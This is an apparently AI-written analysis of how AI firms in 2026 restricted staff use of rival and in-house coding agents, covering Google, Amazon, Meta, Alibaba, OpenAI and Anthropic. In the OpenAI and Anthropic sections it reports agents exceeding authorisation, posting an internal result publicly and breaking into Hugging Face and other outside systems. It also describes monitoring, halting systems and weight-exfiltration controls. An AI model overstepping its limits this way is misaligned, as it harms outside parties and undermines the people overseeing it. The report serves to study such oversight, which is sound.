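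Scarce computing capacity explains the quotas well but the ban less well. A former employee told Bloomberg that engineers often hit capacity limits when using Google's internal coding tools, because projects were competing for computing power. Google also restricted Meta's access to Gemini for lack of capacity, according to Business Today's *AI is changing how you work*. If anything, the shortage was a reason to let engineers use Claude Code, since requests to Anthropic would have taken some load off Gemini. But once Google hosts Claude itself, every request uses Google's own scarce machines, so a quota makes sense. A quota does little for security, because an engineer can reveal a short secret in the first request of the day.

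Cost may have played a part at Amazon. *Amazon’s $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI’s runaway costs* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had spent $1.8 million on a Claude job that ran 860 per cent over budget and failed. That story appeared in July 2026, after Amazon had opened access to the tool, so it can't show why the company had restricted it earlier. In October, Amazon published guidance that discouraged engineers from running up AI use for its own sake but set no limits on individuals, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon discourages employees from ‘tokenmaxxing’ as AI usage drives up costs*. By then its leaders were stressing results over the choice of tool, as Terkowitz (2026) did in a message to staff, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*.

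Amazon also had reason to fear faulty code. It acknowledged that badly implemented AI-generated code had contributed to outages, according to Futurism. This may be why its approval rule applied specifically to production code. Prototype code can be just as secret as production code, but a mistake in it doesn't take a live product offline. But Kiro can write faulty code too, so this fear doesn't explain why Amazon preferred it to Claude Code.

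Security still seems to have mattered, particularly at Google. The company keeps its codebase secret even from its own customers. The Information reported that Google cannot publicly release models trained on its private code. When Google opened access to Claude, it did not allow Anthropic's agent and required engineers to use a route it could monitor. These restrictions fit a security motive well, although they also keep engineers on a Google product. Security better explains why Google restricted access in this way than why it took so long to grant it.

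### How long the restrictions lasted

Google's general rule lasted about 15 months, from June 2025 to September 2026. Amazon released Codex to staff about seven months after labeling it "Do Not Use". The May announcement about Claude Code came a little over five months after the November memo, but some engineers had approval or used it outside production during that time.

The adoption lag may be longer than these periods, because engineers need time to learn a new tool and a quota may keep their use low. It may have been much shorter for a DeepMind team with an exception. The 15 months don't apply to any single model, since Opus 5 did not exist when Google introduced the rule. Most Google engineers who wanted Claude Code itself were still waiting after September.

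The amount of work lost can't be calculated from these months alone, because engineers had other AI tools in the meantime. Suppose an engineer's weekly coding tasks take 20 hours by hand, 12 with the in-house tool and 10 with Claude Code. The restriction then adds 2 hours a week, compared with 10 if the engineer had no AI tool. If the in-house tool is overloaded and unavailable for a quarter of the tasks, the engineer does those by hand, the week's tasks take 14 hours, and the restriction adds 4 hours.

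The gap in quality between the tools is unknown and probably differed between the two companies. Kiro and Claude Code both use Claude models, so an Amazon engineer who had to use Kiro lost only any advantages of Anthropic's agent. Google's engineers had to use a different model, which may have been weaker at coding in general but better suited to Google's private code. The view that Claude was better came from engineers' opinions, not from a published comparison on Google's own work.

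Comparing DeepMind's Claude users with other Google engineers wouldn't show whether Claude sped up their work, because the exceptions went to selected teams and priority projects that might have moved faster anyway. Google could make a fairer comparison by recording what happened when engineers used up their Claude quota partway through a job and had to continue with Gemini, since this would compare the same people on similar work. Google has not published any such data.

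## Meta, Alibaba and rivals that cut each other off

Google and Amazon restricted rival coding tools partly to control what information left the company. Meta, by contrast, worried that text written by such tools could get into its training data and cause it to copy a rival's model by accident. In 2026 it was building its own coding agent, MetaCode, while its engineers still relied on Claude Code and Codex.

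### Meta's limits on Claude Code and Codex

The Information reported the limits in June 2026 after reviewing internal guidelines. They applied to engineers in the applied AI engineering division, which Meta had recently created to catch up in AI. According to The Decoder's *Meta restricts use of Claude Code and Codex*, a summary of that report, engineers could not use AI output to create test tasks or to analyse code, and Meta still required human review. In one memo, Meta told teams to pause some tasks that used the outside models. It warned that the models' output could reach Meta's training data and cause "serious escalations with partner companies", which presumably meant complaints, suspended accounts or a lawsuit. Meta has not said which tasks it paused or for how long. It told reporters that it had clear rules for the responsible use of AI tools.

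Meta started with this division because of the work it does. Its engineers write programming challenges that Meta turns into training data, according to The State of AI's *Meta caps employee AI usage*. Mann's *How Meta Plans to Close the Gap with Anthropic and OpenAI* reports that the division's head, Maher Saba, also asked engineers across the company to write at least one code change a week for the models to learn from.

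Meta was trying to cut its AI bill at the same time. It was on track to spend billions of dollars on internal AI use in 2026, and in June it told about 6,000 employees that it was building a system to track their usage and set budgets, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Plans to Crack Down on Employee Token Use* (2026). Cost could justify a cap on how much engineers use Claude Code, but neither cost nor the promotion of MetaCode is a good reason to forbid it for test tasks and allow it for other work. The limits on particular tasks make most sense as a way to avoid breaking Anthropic's and OpenAI's contracts.

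### How a rival's output gets into training data

Distillation is usually deliberate. Accidental distillation takes more steps, and nobody has to intend it.

Suppose Meta uses reinforcement learning to make its model better at fixing bugs. The model attempts each task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Each task needs a broken program, a description of the fault and a set of tests that only a correct repair will pass. Training requires thousands of these tasks, and they are slow to write, so an engineer asks Claude Code for one and gets a faulty calendar program with twelve tests.

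The engineer checks the task and saves it in a shared repository under their own name. Nothing in the file shows that Claude wrote it. Weeks later, another team collects every task in the repository that meets its quality standard and starts a training run. Meta's model attempts the calendar task hundreds of times, and Claude's twelve tests determine which attempts count as correct.

Ordinary code can enter the training data more directly. An engineer uses Codex to repair a product, and a colleague approves the change. If Meta later collects approved changes as examples of good work, its model learns to imitate Codex's code. Code analysis carries a similar risk. If someone saves Claude's explanation of why one solution is better than another, later training on it could teach Meta's model the same preferences.

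These routes probably transfer very different amounts of ability. A test only gives the new model a pass or fail result, while a written solution shows it how to do the work. A few hundred of Claude's test tasks might therefore improve Meta's model very little and still put Meta in breach of contract.

Mistakes are also hard to undo. If Meta had 20,000 tasks and an outside agent such as Claude had written 600 of them, unlabelled, checking them all at ten minutes each would take more than 3,300 hours, and the reviewer might still not recognise the agent's work. If training has already happened, deleting the files doesn't remove what the model learned from them, and Meta might have to repeat the run from an earlier copy of the model. Human review can catch a faulty test, but it doesn't change who wrote it. Recording which tool produced each file when an engineer saves it would take much less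 work, and a pause would give Meta time to set up such a system.

### What the contracts forbid

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers to "access the Services to build a competing product or service". The ban expressly includes training competing AI models, though Anthropic can approve exceptions. Customers own the outputs. Meta could use a function written by Claude in Instagram and would own it, but couldn't train a competing model on it.

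OpenAI and Google also ban customers from using outputs to build competing systems, according to The Decoder. Their clauses have generally targeted competing AI models, so Anthropic's wording is broader. Read literally, it would bar Meta from using Claude Code to write MetaCode's menus, even if none of Claude's output was used as training data. Meta may have negotiated different terms, as large customers often do, but its contracts with Anthropic and OpenAI are not public.

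Anthropic's customer help page, *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*, states the rule more broadly, prohibiting customers from training or developing AI models without written permission. Anthropic gives a safety reason, that a model trained on Claude's outputs would lack Claude's safety measures and Anthropic couldn't monitor its use. It also gives a commercial reason, that customers would be using Anthropic's investment to build direct competitors. The contract singles out competing products, which fits the commercial reason better, since a model built by a company that doesn't compete with Anthropic, such as a supermarket, could also lack Claude's safety measures.

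Anthropic can suspend a customer that it reasonably believes has broken the rule. It promises only "reasonable efforts" to give written notice and accepts no liability for the customer's losses. If thousands of a company's engineers use Claude Code every day, a suspension could hurt the company long before a lawsuit reached a hearing.

### Keeping a rival's material out

Unlike most confidentiality rules, which stop a company's own material from getting out, Meta's limits keep a rival's material from getting in. The usual protections do little to prevent that. Zero data retention removes the vendor's copy of a conversation, but the answer is still in the customer's repository. Running Claude Code through a company's own cloud, as Amazon does, doesn't help either, because the output is still Claude's. Central logs are more useful because a company can use them to identify which model wrote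 a piece of text.

Rules that keep out a rival's output are a more distinctive burden on model builders than confidentiality rules are. Ordinary software firms also need confidentiality rules to protect secrets such as source code, passwords and customer records. But a company that sells payroll software doesn't train a rival to Claude, so the ban on competing use barely affects it.

The limits reported at Meta don't necessarily hold up more work than a confidentiality rule, which can apply to every repository in a company. They applied to one division and to certain tasks there, but those tasks are the ones that improve the next model. An engineer who writes training tasks may have to write them by hand or use Meta's own models, which are the ones Meta is trying to improve. In May, Orosz (2026) reported in *The Pulse* that Meta had forced some engineers to move to data labelling, or preparing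 examples for training. Meta may have done this partly to get data that no rival's model had written.

The limits could also spread to engineers who have never worked on a model. If Meta trains on code changes from across the company, any engineer who uses Claude Code could add Claude's output to the training data. Meta would then have to label or exclude that code, or restrict Claude Code across the company. Google could have the same problem, because it trained one of its coding models on internal technical data, and since September 2026 its engineers have been able to write code with Claude Opus 5. Google may have Anthropic's permission to train on that code, or it may filter it out.

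### Alibaba's ban on Claude Code

Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that develops the Qwen models, was encouraging its staff to use outside AI tools as late as March 2026. Under a plan described in *Alibaba is currently pushing forward with an internal plan* (2026), employees would get free use of in-house tools such as Qoder, Alibaba's coding platform, and could be reimbursed for outside development tools. Less than four months later, Alibaba told them to stop using Claude Code.

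*Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a letter that Anthropic sent to two US senators on 10 June, accusing Alibaba of distillation. Anthropic alleged that operators linked to Alibaba and its Qwen lab had more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. It had earlier attributed about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Alibaba has not publicly responded, and outsiders have only Anthropic's count.

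If the figures are right, each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day. A busy programmer could send that many, so Anthropic would have had trouble spotting the campaign from any one account. It had already begun looking for other signs. In late June or early July, developers found that Claude Code was checking users' time zones and their proxy settings, which show whether traffic passes through another machine. Claude Code then added subtle markers to the prompts it sent to Anthropic, which could help identify users linked to China, where Anthropic restricts access. An Anthropic employee wrote on X that the feature was an experiment begun in March to stop unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation, according to Reuters' *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says*.

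Alibaba's ban on Claude Code took effect on 10 July. Caixin's *Alibaba Bans Staff From Using Anthropic AI Tools Over Security Concerns* (2026) cited an Alibaba insider who confirmed it, and Reuters cited an unnamed source who said staff were to use Qoder instead. Alibaba had put Claude Code on a list of high-risk software, citing "back-door risks", according to a South China Morning Post report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba bans Anthropic's Claude Code after an alleged hidden China-detection backdoor*. Several newsrooms reported the ban, so the ban itself is fairly well established.

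Alibaba had a legitimate security concern. A program with the same access to a computer as the engineer using it was sending information to its maker without notifying the engineer, and Alibaba couldn't be sure what a later update might send. But the hidden feature the developers had described was for identifying users, so it wasn't a back door in the usual sense of a hidden way into a system.

Security was Alibaba's stated reason for the ban, but the company had others. Anthropic's restrictions meant that Alibaba's staff probably shouldn't have been using Claude Code. A Reuters source quoted in Srivastava's *Alibaba tells employees to stop using Claude Code* said that individual programmers in China get around the restrictions by routing their traffic through servers in the United States, but that companies worry more about legal compliance. After the accusation, any staff member who kept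 using the tool might have given Anthropic more evidence against Alibaba. The ban also sent programmers to Alibaba's own product. Alibaba might therefore have banned Claude Code that summer even if nobody had found the hidden markers.

### Vendors that withdraw access

Alibaba chose to give up Claude Code, but a vendor can also withdraw a tool. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to the Claude API, the interface through which other programs use the model. Anthropic told Wired that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code in breach of its terms. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models was standard industry practice. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. OpenAI had its own coding agent, Codex, so its engineers probably lost less than engineers at a company without a strong agent would have.

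A year later OpenAI planned a cut-off that would have affected far more people. Cursor is a code editor that offers models from several AI companies. Elon Musk's SpaceX had already absorbed xAI, which makes the Grok models, when it bought Cursor for $60 billion in August 2026. Two weeks after the purchase closed, OpenAI announced that it would end its contract with Cursor and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date.

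OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*, Musk admitted that xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its own models. The risk was greater with Cursor because it handles both the request and the answer when a programmer uses an OpenAI model through Cursor's own service. Its owner could in principle collect large amounts of OpenAI's output without opening any false accounts.

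OpenAI's contract let it cancel within a limited period after Cursor changed owners. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the most the contract allowed, but said it would supply no new models in the meantime. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, said that OpenAI's models served only about 5 per cent of user traffic. He also said Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure for our business", as International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reported.

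Users could have worked around the shutoff by connecting their own OpenAI accounts to Cursor and paying OpenAI directly, although this would not have worked for autocomplete or background agents, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026). They could also have installed OpenAI's Codex extension in the editor or switched to another company's model.

OpenAI never carried out the shutoff. On 12 November it extended Cursor's access without setting a new end date, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the editor Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the editor now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said the agreement contained stronger protections on the use of its models and their outputs, and that technical progress by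 both companies had made it possible. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* notes that neither company disclosed the financial terms.

OpenAI hasn't explained what the protections are, so outsiders can't tell whether they solved the problem it described in August. There may also have been commercial reasons to settle. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays TechCrunch's unconfirmed suggestions that OpenAI wanted more revenue before its stock market listing and that SpaceX hoped to rent it data centre capacity.

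Anthropic dealt with the same new owner differently. When OpenAI announced its departure, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said Anthropic would provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor. According to Clubic, Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use its data centres. Claude's outputs could be as useful as OpenAI's for training Grok. Anthropic may have had better contractual protection or thought the relationship was worth the risk.

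### Why ordinary software firms seldom lose access

A vendor has little reason to cut off an ordinary software firm. If a payroll company uses Claude Code, Anthropic earns money and doesn't help a competitor. The standard contract doesn't give the payroll company much protection, because Anthropic may end it for any reason with 30 days' notice. The payroll company is less likely to lose access than OpenAI or Meta mainly because Anthropic wants to keep it as a customer.

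Ordinary customers regularly face the retirement of old models. In June 2026 OpenAI gave notice that it would shut down GPT-5 in its API on 11 December and recommended a newer model, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). OpenAI usually gives six months' notice for widely available models. Customers have to test the replacement and perhaps change some code, but they can keep the same vendor.

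There are exceptions. A software firm that sells a coding assistant might count as a competitor under Anthropic's terms even if it has never trained a model. A firm can also become part of a rival through a takeover, as Cursor did. Government restrictions can also lead to everyone losing access to a model. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest Mythos and Fable models because officials feared that military intelligence users in China and elsewhere might obtain them. Anthropic responded by disabling the models worldwide, as Freifeld reported, so customers with no connection to China also lost access.

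A model builder's obvious protection against being cut off is a good coding agent of its own. The Next Web's *Meta is telling engineers to handle Claude Code and Codex with care* (2026) pointed out that Google's cap on Meta's use of Gemini made building one more urgent for Meta. But Meta's engineers need Claude Code and Codex until MetaCode, the company's own agent, is good enough to replace them, and as MetaCode improves, the vendors of those tools have less reason to keep supplying Meta.

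## OpenAI: limits on its own agents after the 2026 incidents

A vendor can't cut off a developer's access to its own coding agent, but the developer may decide that the agent is too risky to use. OpenAI restricted its agents several times in 2026 after they repeatedly went beyond what staff had authorised. In one case they posted an internal result publicly, and in another they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

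Some of these restrictions affected OpenAI's own use of AI much more than others. When OpenAI stops training a model or evaluating it (testing what it can do and how it behaves), its engineers keep the tools they have and wait longer for a better model. Adoption falls directly only when staff can't use a model for their own work.

### What OpenAI paused

The table lists the pauses in the order in which OpenAI disclosed them.

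| Disclosed in 2026 | Training | Evaluation | Staff use of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July | No pause reported | No pause reported | One long-horizon model withdrawn, then partly restored |
| 7 August | Astra work that missed new security requirements | Astra work that missed the same requirements | Unclear |
| 18 August | Two-week pause for the latest models meant for release | Runs with tools paused, then resumed case by case | Research runs with tools possibly included |
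| September | Most capable models, 20 September to 1 October | Same models and dates | Use of tools by the same models |

The July disclosure describes the clearest limit on adoption. Some OpenAI staff had been using a model built to work unaided for very long periods, which had already disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI withdrew the model, strengthened its safeguards and then restored limited access, several weeks before publishing *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company didn't give the dates of the withdrawal or the number of users, so outsiders can't work out how much work the withdrawal delayed.

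Staff who regained access to the model also faced interruptions. OpenAI called its first safeguards "deliberately conservative" and said it was still reducing unnecessary stops. When the monitoring system pauses a session, the user can check what happened and let the model continue. The model's main advantage was that it could work through the night, but a pause can last until the user sees the alert. If the system pauses a job at eight in the evening and the engineer sees the alert at nine the next morning, the job loses 13 hours to what may be a false alarm.

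In August OpenAI restricted work on Astra, then its next major model, saying it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, roughly the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. It paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later OpenAI had still not moved many Astra workloads to more secure systems, and it was moving safety and alignment research first. It described the affected work mainly as training and evaluation, so it isn't clear whether anyone lost Astra as a tool for other work.

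OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed two further pauses. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). These pauses did not take away any tool that engineers were already using. If a better model reached staff two weeks late as a result, they went without its improvements for those two weeks.

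The other pause came immediately after the Hugging Face incident in July and was closer to researchers' daily work. OpenAI stopped its most capable models that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet from running in its research clusters, the groups of machines it uses for experiments. It restored a limited way to run code "fairly quickly" and then decided case by case what else could resume. Some of the paused runs would have been tests of the models themselves, and in others a researcher may have been using a model to carry out an experiment. OpenAI did not say how many there were of each kind. Engineers using Codex on ordinary product code were probably working outside those clusters and may not have noticed the pause.

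In September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and stopped them from using tools. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) dates the pause in training and evaluation from 20 September to 1 October, and the Chinese technology site IT之家 gives its length as 11 days. According to a company statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026), training and inference (running a trained model) resumed on 1 October. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* specifies that this included internal inference.

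For up to 11 days, researchers could not use agents based on OpenAI's most capable models to run experiments. This directly limited adoption, and seems to have been the broadest such limit that OpenAI imposed that year. But it lasted at most about 3 per cent of the year, and staff may still have been able to use weaker models. OpenAI's accounts don't make clear which models counted as the most capable, or whether engineers had to stop any of their everyday Codex sessions.

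### The rules by November

OpenAI set out its new rules in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. The rules divide a model's life into research, use by employees and release to customers, and require a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The strictest limits apply during research, when OpenAI knows least about how the model behaves.

OpenAI no longer gives models in training access to the live internet. It built an "offline world" of stored web pages where they can practise searching and using applications. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the company says training and most evaluation don't need the live internet. It will keep the restriction until its safeguards justify wider access, but it hasn't said what improvement would be enough.

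This rule applies to the model, but it may give researchers more work. To teach a model to book train tickets, for example, a researcher can't send it to a real booking site. Someone has to make a working copy of the site and update it when the real site changes. Thousands of researchers build, alter and test such training environments, according to an anonymous OpenAI security engineer quoted in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). The engineer thought that people on X who kept telling OpenAI to simply unplug its models didn't understand how many tools and resources training requires.

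Before the new policy, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had objected more strongly, saying that separating AI data centres from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, "in Iowa" or wherever they happened to be. He also doubted that the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone. OpenAI chose a less drastic plan. It cut the models off without requiring researchers to move, and after the Hugging Face incident it kept some connections for logging, performance data and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Anthropic had begun restricting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI's October announcement, so OpenAI was not acting alone.

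Researchers also have to document why a major training run is safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argued that no reinforcement learning run on a frontier model should continue without structured safety documentation. A full safety case, a term from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, is a detailed, evidence-backed argument about a system's risks. OpenAI called this an aspiration in September, but by late October it said it was using safety cases to decide whether frontier training and evaluation could go ahead. How much this slows researchers depends on how long a case takes to write and approve, and on whether a small change to a run requires a new one. OpenAI has given no figures for either. Fixing a bug in the ChatGPT website with Codex presumably doesn't require a safety case.

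The monitoring rule affects many more people. Before the summer, OpenAI monitored its internal coding agents and its largest training runs, but not every run in which a model used tools. In August it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, and by November it had extended the requirement to all internal deployments with tools, so employees can use an agent for practical work only if it is monitored.

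Once a model passes the tests for internal deployment, employees can connect it to the internet, Slack, the company's code and its internal infrastructure, according to IT之家. The 2026 rules therefore mainly delay the arrival of a new model and then allow it broad access, whereas the project compartments OpenAI used for o1 kept an engineer's agent away from other teams' work however well the agent behaved. Presumably, an agent still can't open a project that the employee using it isn't cleared for.

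Around the start of December, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, reportedly told staff not to ask the company's models cryptography questions or use them for their own open-ended research on the subject. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* attributes this to The Information, which had reviewed an internal message. OpenAI has not publicly confirmed it. Chen reportedly feared that a breakthrough could "melt the internet", because so much online security depends on encryption. OpenAI continued some cryptography work, but reportedly limited internal research on breaking encryption to people who needed to know about it.

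That restriction could put OpenAI at a considerable disadvantage in one narrow field. On the day the story appeared, Anthropic published four theoretical papers on lattice cryptography, one of the areas Chen had reportedly named, with results found using unreleased Claude models. Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for current security systems. Most OpenAI engineers never work on breaking encryption, so the rule would barely affect the company's overall use of AI.

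### What the rules cost

OpenAI says its requirements slow the release of new models, and it cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it held back. The delay affects customers, but it may not affect staff, who may already be using models that OpenAI considers too risky to sell. Inc. Russia, summarising an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, says staff at OpenAI and Anthropic doubt that the companies can safely release their most powerful models, which only the companies themselves use so far. Slower releases could therefore widen the gap between the AI that OpenAI's engineers use and the AI its customers can use. OpenAI hasn't said whether its staff could use GPT-6.1 Astra while it was holding the model back.

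In August OpenAI said that securing its research systems had required substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not say how much money or time this took. Reuters reported, citing one unnamed source, that OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security the same month. This may be part of what OpenAI was referring to, although the engineers may have been working on defences against spies and hackers as well as against OpenAI's own agents.

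The most precise published figure is OpenAI's August estimate that monitoring takes compute equal to roughly 20 per cent "of the inference compute being monitored". Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports the estimate in almost the same words. The percentage applies only to the compute being monitored, not to all of OpenAI's computing power, a fifth of which would be a far greater burden.

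If OpenAI has 100 units of computing power and uses 30 of them for inference that it has to monitor, monitoring needs another 6 units, or 6 per cent of the total. If the company had to fit both into the original 30 units, 25 would go to inference and 5 to monitoring, so it would do about a sixth less inference. OpenAI added that the overhead varied substantially between training and evaluation workloads. The estimate predates the November rules, under which OpenAI monitors more of its models' activity. Monitoring probably uses more computing power in total now, unless it has become more efficient.

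The 20 per cent doesn't include the computing power OpenAI uses to test its defences. In October the company said it had reserved "substantial compute" to have its own models continuously attack its research systems. That compute can't be used for training or researchers' experiments, but OpenAI didn't say how much it had reserved.

It also doesn't include the time people lose to false alarms. In August OpenAI expected its teams to pause any activity that set off a highest-priority alert if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. When it prepared to release Astra, it warned customers that similar safeguards might stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. Staff have probably had the same trouble. OpenAI can also lose time if the safeguards fail. According to EconoTimes, its system for halting research jobs, Control Room, stops the output of the most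 capable research models whenever Control Room is unavailable. A fault there could interrupt much research even if every model was behaving well.

### Why OpenAI imposed them

OpenAI's main stated reason was to stop its models from harming people outside the company. This explains the offline training best, because a model can't attack anyone else's website during training if it can't reach the internet. It also explains the reported limit on cryptography, since OpenAI would have little commercial reason to keep its researchers from a discovery that a rival might make first.

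OpenAI also wanted to prevent leaks, but this was a lesser motive. It withdrew its long-horizon model partly because an agent had posted an internal result in public. In November the company listed data leaks and the sending of sensitive information to unauthorised destinations among the main risks of employees' use, according to IT之家. Offline training also helps prevent leaks, because a model that can't contact an outside website can't send it a training recipe. But OpenAI still let employees' agents read Slack and the company's code, which it would have had good reason to stop if secrecy had been its main concern.

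OpenAI's own risk policy best explains the August halt to work on Astra. Since 2025, its *Preparedness Framework* has required sufficient safeguards for any model that reaches the "Critical" level during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI restricted it because of what it might be able to do. OpenAI halted the work before concluding, around 1 September, that Astra had reached the Critical level. The policy exists to prevent severe harm, so this motive overlaps with the concern for outsiders. OpenAI's leaders can reject the internal safety group's recommendations, subject to oversight by a board committee. They can also change the policy, and the company was rewriting it by August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

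OpenAI also had reasons to present its rules favourably. California sued the company the week it published the rules, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" over its agents. The lawsuit came too late to have caused the summer and September pauses, but most of what outsiders know about those pauses comes from OpenAI's own posts.

Independent evidence may come from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI has agreed to let all four examine its models and safeguards. Depending on the evaluation, they may see source code, training data and saved copies of unreleased models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI's secrecy rules are supposed to protect the same kinds of material, and in October the company had dismissed three researchers whom it suspected of leaking model designs to an outsider working with METR. The four will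 assess whether the models are safe and the safeguards work, but none of the assignments announced so far includes measuring how much research the safeguards delay.

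## Anthropic: heavy internal use under security controls

Anthropic says Claude writes most of its code. The company has much the same kinds of secrets to protect as OpenAI, and in 2026 it too slowed some of its work after its models broke into outside systems. But its engineers have an advantage over most programmers because their employer owns the model they use.

### What owning the model solves

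When Anthropic's engineers use Claude Code, their files go to a model that Anthropic runs itself, whereas a customer's files go to an outside company. A training recipe in a settings file is still sent from the engineer's laptop to a server, but no other AI developer receives it. Anthropic can therefore let agents read code that it would never send to a vendor.

Anthropic doesn't own all the machines, though. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company acknowledges in the prospectus for its planned stock market listing that it relies on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom for computing infrastructure, and that major cloud providers compete with it. A cloud provider's employee with enough control over a machine might be able to read what runs on it. But Anthropic needs that computing power to train and sell its models whether or not its engineers use agents,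 so the agents probably add little to this risk.

Anthropic also decides how long to keep its engineers' prompts and who may read them. Microsoft barred its staff from using Claude Fable 5 while its lawyers studied Anthropic's data retention terms, a delay Anthropic's own staff had no reason to face. But logs of the engineers' conversations with Claude still exist, and a rival who stole them could learn a lot about Anthropic's next model.

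Anthropic's controls haven't always covered contractors who use its models on the company's behalf. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats. Anthropic took eleven months to notice. The failure concerned dangerous answers rather than leaked secrets, but a company can miss a gap in its secrecy rules in the same way.

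Another advantage is that staff can use a model before customers can. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model, called only Model 2, that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic had no plans to release the model, so a software firm couldn't buy access to it.

An unreleased model is itself a secret. If a new Claude model could do a week of engineering work unaided, every employee who used it would know that Anthropic had found a way to achieve this, and a rival who heard about it would know which line of research to fund. Anthropic can limit the risk by giving the model to fewer people, but then fewer people benefit from it. It doesn't face this trade-off with a model already on sale.

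Owning the model also doesn't protect Anthropic from its own staff. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that the company warned in its prospectus that someone could get a job there under a false identity to reach its secrets, and that outsiders could pressure employees to share them. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning isn't evidence that either has happened.

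The own-model argument therefore holds for the risk from vendors, but it has little bearing on other risks, such as those from cloud hosts, contractors and insiders. Ordinary software firms face those risks too, and most also face the vendor risk, but Anthropic has more to lose if its other defences fail.

### The May 2025 security standard

Anthropic tightened its defences on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections from its own safety policy. Some restrict what the model will help users do, and others are security measures meant to stop thieves from taking its weights.

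Anthropic said it had more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. The controls cover an attack from the first break-in, through movement between machines, to theft of the model weights. Anthropic reserved the option to change the controls, or to turn them off for a model found not to need them.

One control requires two people to authorise access to the weights. If one engineer could open the weights alone, so could that engineer's AI agent, and a hidden instruction could cause it to copy them. The rule means that somebody else would have to approve the agent's access. Most engineers would barely notice the rule, since they send prompts to a running model and never need the weights file. Researchers who study the numbers inside a model probably notice it more.

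Another control, binary allowlisting, lets a work computer run only programs on an approved list, which could interrupt an agent more often. If an agent downloads an unfamiliar tool, the computer may block it, and the engineer then has to ask for approval or find another way. The agent can probably still write and run a short script in a programming language already on the list.

Anthropic also limited how fast data can leave the secure systems that hold the weights. Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, describes the purpose as preventing anyone from stealing the entire set of weights. The limit works because the weights are so large. Anthropic hasn't published its figure, but if the limit were one megabyte per second, copying out the two-terabyte file of a model with one trillion weights would take about 23 days. A thief could shrink the file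 to a quarter of its size by storing each weight less precisely, which would make the model somewhat worse, but the transfer would still take almost six days of continuous copying, during which the security team could notice it.

A training recipe might take up ten kilobytes, or a few pages of text. At the same speed, it could be copied out in a hundredth of a second. If Anthropic made the limit ten times stricter, copying out the full weights would take about 230 days, but the recipe would take only a tenth of a second. The recipe is about as long as an ordinary answer from Claude, so a limit strict enough to stop it would also stop Claude from answering users.

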